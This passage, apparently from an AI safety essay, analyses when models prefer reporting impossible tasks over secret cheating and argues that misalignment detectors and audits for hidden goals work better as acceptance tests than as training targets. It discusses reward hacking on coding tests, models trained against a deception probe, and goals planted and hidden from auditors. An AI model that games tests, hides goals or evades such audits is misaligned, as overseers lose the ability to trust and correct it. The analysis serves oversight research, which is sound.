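$$r\,[1-\sigma(1-w)]>u$$

where *r* is the reward for a report, σ is the share of reports that the developer checks, *w* is the chance that the task really is impossible, and *u* is the average payoff from secret cheating. Suppose secret cheating earns 0.8 on average, a report earns 0.9, and the developer checks one report in five. Reporting then pays more than secret cheating only if the task has at least a 44% chance of being impossible. The developer can't easily set these numbers, because *u* depends on how much cheating the monitor misses.

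In simulations of a network that learned all its tasks together, honest reports often failed to replace secret cheating when the developer started rewarding reports and penalizing cheating at the same time. Rewarding reports from the start of training prevented this in nearly all runs.

### The requirement as an acceptance test

The original requirement makes more sense as a condition for accepting a finished model than as a training target. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* defends this use of detectors. The post compares validation and training to two ways of looking for a French speaker. If you ask strangers to translate a phrase, the first who can do it probably speaks French, but if you put up a poster offering a million pounds for the translation, the first person who walks past will look it up.

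If every model comes from the same process, the company can discard any number of failed models without weakening the audit. In the earlier example, any accepted model has a 4% chance of a hidden goal, whether it was the first candidate or the fifth. If the company instead adjusts its training after each failure until a model passes, it may gradually find a training method that defeats the audit.

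An acceptance test can't make up for a training process that mostly produces misaligned models. In the post's opening example, 90% of the ideas for training a model produce a misaligned one. If 90% of models had a hidden goal and an audit detected 60% of those, 78% of the models that passed would still have one. The post also concedes that if only 1% of models are aligned, and they are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

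The test also needs detectors that were not used in training. Hochberg reanalyzed 266 training runs in which a probe for deception had affected the reward for writing code. After training, 119 of the models received a low score from the probe. In 75 of these, the share of solutions that passed a visible test was more than 10 percentage points higher than the share that passed all the tests, including hidden ones. Scoring the same text with the original model flagged 52 of the 119, but 33 of the remaining 67 still had a gap that large. Runs with heavier penalties had fewer of the largest gaps, so the training may have done some good. However, the low scores were not enough to identify the good models.

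In the best case, several teams uninvolved in its training examine the finished model. One team sees only text, another can inspect the internals, and a third can retrain copies. Beforehand, outsiders plant many kinds of goals in copies of the model, and train some copies to hide them. They also include untouched copies. The teams' results on all these copies measure the audit's power and its false alarm rate. If the teams together find 95% of the planted goals and then find no hidden goal in the model itself, a prior 10% chance that it has one falls to about 0.6%, provided that natural goals are no harder to find than planted ones.

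A goal that has no effect on what the model does in any situation is harmless, but auditors see only a sample of situations. Somebody who plants a goal may also be able to hide its signals from every observer without the secret key, as with undetectable watermarks. The acceptance should therefore apply only to the uses that the auditors tested. If the company later lets the shopping assistant make purchases by itself, it should repeat the audit with purchases included.
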